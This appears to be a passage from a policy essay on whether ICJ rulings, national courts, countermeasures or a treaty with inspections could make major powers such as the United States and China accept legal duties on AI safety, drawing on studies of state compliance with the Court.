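Researchers usually measure compliance by studying what the losing state did after each judgment. Colter Paulson counted a state as complying if it accepted the judgment as final and made a reasonable, good-faith effort to carry it out. Webb uses the same definition. *Why Comply* (Jones, 2014) covers only judgments on the merits after the Nicaragua case, leaving out advisory opinions and interim orders. The table also includes findings by Constanze Schulte and Matei Alexianu, as Garay and colleagues report them.

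| Study | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte (2004) | Judgments and interim orders | Open defiance of judgments in only four disputes, but a much worse record for interim orders |
| Paulson (2004) | Final judgments | Full compliance with 80% from 1946 to 1987 and 60% from 1987 to 2004 |
| Jones | Merits judgments after the Nicaragua case | No case of direct and persistent defiance |
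| Webb | 20 final judgments over about a decade | Five with full compliance, four partial, four none; five imposed no obligation |
| Alexianu (2023) | Interim orders | Compliance of around 50%, and falling |

Webb's categories account for only 18 of the 20 judgments. Thirteen of those 18 required a state to do something, and states fully complied with five of the 13, or 38%. This looks much worse than the compliance found in older studies, but recent judgments have had less time to take effect. For example, the Court ruled in 2023 that the United States owed Iran compensation and left the two countries to negotiate the amount. Webb counts the United States as not complying because nobody had reported any talks by that October.

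The definition of defiance can also make states look more compliant. Jones found no direct defiance even though Texas had executed Medellín, presumably because the federal government had tried to comply. A Mexican official might reasonably have called the execution defiance.

A more serious problem is that the cases are not a random sample. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) reports the legal scholar Yuval Shany's objection that states may bring only disputes that are easy to resolve. In 1984, while contesting the Court's right to hear Nicaragua's case, the United States accepted a ruling on its sea boundary with Canada that the two countries had requested together. Aloysius Llamzon, another scholar whom Webb cites, suspects that compliance improved after the Nicaragua case partly because the Court became more cautious about accepting jurisdiction.

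Compliance rates could also understate how willing states are to obey, because states may settle the easiest disputes before anyone sues. But courts have issued very few rulings ordering a great power to restrict a technology it considered vital to its security, so a 60% or 80% compliance rate in disputes over borders and fishing grounds is weak evidence of how the United States would treat a ruling on AI.

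China and Russia both resisted cases brought against them under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but Russia later settled. Webb found that states appeared to have complied with all but one of fifteen final decisions under the convention. The exception was the 2016 award that rejected China's claims in the South China Sea, which China called "null and void". Russia refused to appear when the Netherlands brought a case over Russia's seizure of a Greenpeace ship. The arbitrators awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million in 2017, and the two governments reached a settlement in 2019.

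For urgent AI cases, interim orders would matter most, because a final judgment might come years after a company released a model. Russia ignored the ICJ's 2022 interim order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts non-compliance with the substance of these orders at about 50% since 2001, but finds that states have always filed the compliance reports the Court required. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) explains that the Court's rules have provided for publishing these reports since February 2026. A government that refused to stop a training run might still have to describe its safeguards, which would at least give other governments something to check.

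A vague ruling would be easy to evade. After the Court told Colombia in 2022 to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels, Colombia claimed a partial victory because the judges had not ordered its navy to leave the area. The United States could treat a general order to exercise due diligence over AI the same way.

### After the climate opinion

In May 2026, the General Assembly voted 141 to 8 to adopt Resolution 80/263, which welcomed the ICJ's climate opinion and called on states to comply with their obligations. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Belarus, Iran, Liberia and Yemen voted against it. According to IISD (2026), the Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance and placed a follow-up on its own provisional agenda for 2028.

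China voted for the resolution, as the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* notes, but this is weak evidence that it would accept a ruling on AI. The resolution named no offender, created no new way to enforce the opinion, and reaffirmed the existing climate treaties, which China has joined.

The United States argued that the resolution treated a non-binding opinion as though it imposed obligations, according to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026). It called the duty to prevent significant harm to the global climate a "legally wrong conclusion" that would interfere with each state's right to manage its own energy policy, and it said that only the climate treaties create obligations on climate change. It could easily make the same argument about AI, citing technology policy instead of energy policy, and it would have no AI treaty to point to as an alternative.

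A state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming can claim that the rule does not bind it. The United States would struggle to use this defence against the long-standing duty to prevent harm to neighbouring states. The defence would be more plausible against an extension of that duty to AI, especially since the United States already denies that states have a general due diligence obligation in cyberspace.

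American policy has not followed the opinion. In January 2026, less than six months after the Court gave it, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention as well as the Paris Agreement. Any effect has been easier to see in courts that were already willing to hear climate cases. In October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights drew on the opinion when it held that governments must assess the emissions from burning a field's oil and gas before they approve drilling. It found no violation by Norway in that case.

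In January 2026 the Hague District Court cited the opinion in ruling that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. The court ordered the government to set binding emission targets. The residents relied on the European Convention on Human Rights and might have won without the ICJ's opinion, since Dutch courts had ordered emission cuts before. Vishal Prasad, whose student group began the campaign for the opinion, told the International Bar Association that he expects more such lawsuits.

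### Could national courts do the same for AI?

A Dutch court could probably use an ICJ opinion on AI in the same way. It might interpret the right to life in light of the opinion and order the government to require safety tests for models sold in the Netherlands. Germany's constitution makes the general rules of international law part of federal law and ranks them above ordinary statutes, so a claimant there could also rely directly on the customary duty of prevention. Such rulings would affect American and Chinese companies that want European customers, but could not change how their home governments supervise them.

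National courts can obstruct international law too. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Two years later Italy's Constitutional Court refused to apply the ruling because doing so would deprive the victims of any remedy. Webb observes that governments often respond to the ICJ faster than national courts do, and that those courts can undo a government's response years later.

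In the United States, a claimant could cite *The Paquete Habana*, a 1900 Supreme Court decision that treats customary international law as part of American law. But the same decision lets statutes and executive acts take priority over custom, and *Medellín v. Texas* would make a judge reluctant to enforce even a binding ICJ judgment. A judge would be even more reluctant to order Congress to regulate AI based on an advisory opinion. Negligence suits against companies would be more promising, and an ICJ opinion might help show what precautions were reasonable.

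Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and would be very unlikely to order the government to change its AI policy. National courts are therefore most useful in countries that buy frontier models and least useful against the two governments with the most control over how companies build them.

### Countermeasures

An injured state can also pressure a wrongdoer on its own through countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that the law permits in response to a breach. For example, after France stopped Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on its route to Paris, the United States planned to suspend Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators upheld the plan in 1978 and did not find it clearly disproportionate.

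If an American AI agent shut down part of Brazil's power grid and the United States refused to require safeguards against another shutdown, Brazil might suspend a patent or aviation agreement with the United States until it required them. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, Brazil would first have to call on the United States to comply, notify it of the planned suspension and offer to negotiate, though Brazil could take urgent steps to protect its rights.

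Under the usual limits, Brazil would have to act proportionately and could not use force, violate fundamental human rights, or act merely to punish. It would also be acting at its own risk, because Brazil would be the wrongdoer if a court later found that the United States had breached no duty.

Countermeasures favour powerful states. By retaliating, the United States could hurt Brazil much more than Brazil could hurt it, while a small Pacific state would have almost nothing to suspend. The European Union trades enough to exert real pressure. It could also restrict access to its market without breaking any obligation, in which case it would not need to prove that anyone had violated international law.

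Garay and colleagues want enforcement to depend less on the victim's strength. They argue that states owe compliance with an ICJ judgment to the whole international community, because the Court is a peaceful alternative to war. In their view, any state may therefore take countermeasures against one that defies a judgment. They suggest that the General Assembly could coordinate the response.

This would be a large change, since the Commission deliberately left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures at all. It would also do little about AI if the United States and China never consented to a case, because there would be no judgment to enforce. But Garay and colleagues also argue that the Court can use an advisory opinion to authoritatively identify duties owed to all states. If it identified one for AI, their theory would let any state respond to a breach. Dozens of governments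 acting together might influence the United States or China, but they might also start a trade war over a breach that no court had confirmed.

### Whether a treaty would do more

Critics of litigation argue that campaigners should work for a treaty with inspections instead. The United States and China are more likely to keep promises they have negotiated, and each would want proof that the other was keeping them too. A treaty could define which models it covered, what tests they needed and who could inspect the data centres. A court that finds a general duty of care cannot set these terms by itself.

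The history of weapons control suggests that powerful states are more likely to obey when inspectors can check on them. Inspectors monitored the destruction of American chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States finished in 2023, after missing its 2012 deadline. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme after joining it. AI would be harder to inspect than a chemical stockpile because people can copy software, but training the largest models requires enormous data centres, which inspectors could visit.

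The kind of treaty also matters. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention, which sets out general commitments first and leaves the details to later agreements. They warn that many such conventions have been ineffective, so they suggest combining a wide scope with specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree.

Supporters of an advisory opinion reply that it could help produce such a treaty. Britain had rejected Mauritius's claim to the Chagos Islands for decades, but it began negotiating within four years of the Court's opinion. An opinion on AI could have a similar effect if it led governments to negotiate over which safety tests they owed one another instead of whether they owed any. But the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion is a warning, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban treaty that campaigners later won.

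An opinion could also make negotiations harder if the United States refused to join talks that treated a disputed duty as settled. Sponsors could reduce that risk by presenting the opinion as a minimum standard and leaving the thresholds and inspections to the negotiators. The treaty would still need American and Chinese consent, but the two governments might be more willing to agree if each could inspect the other.
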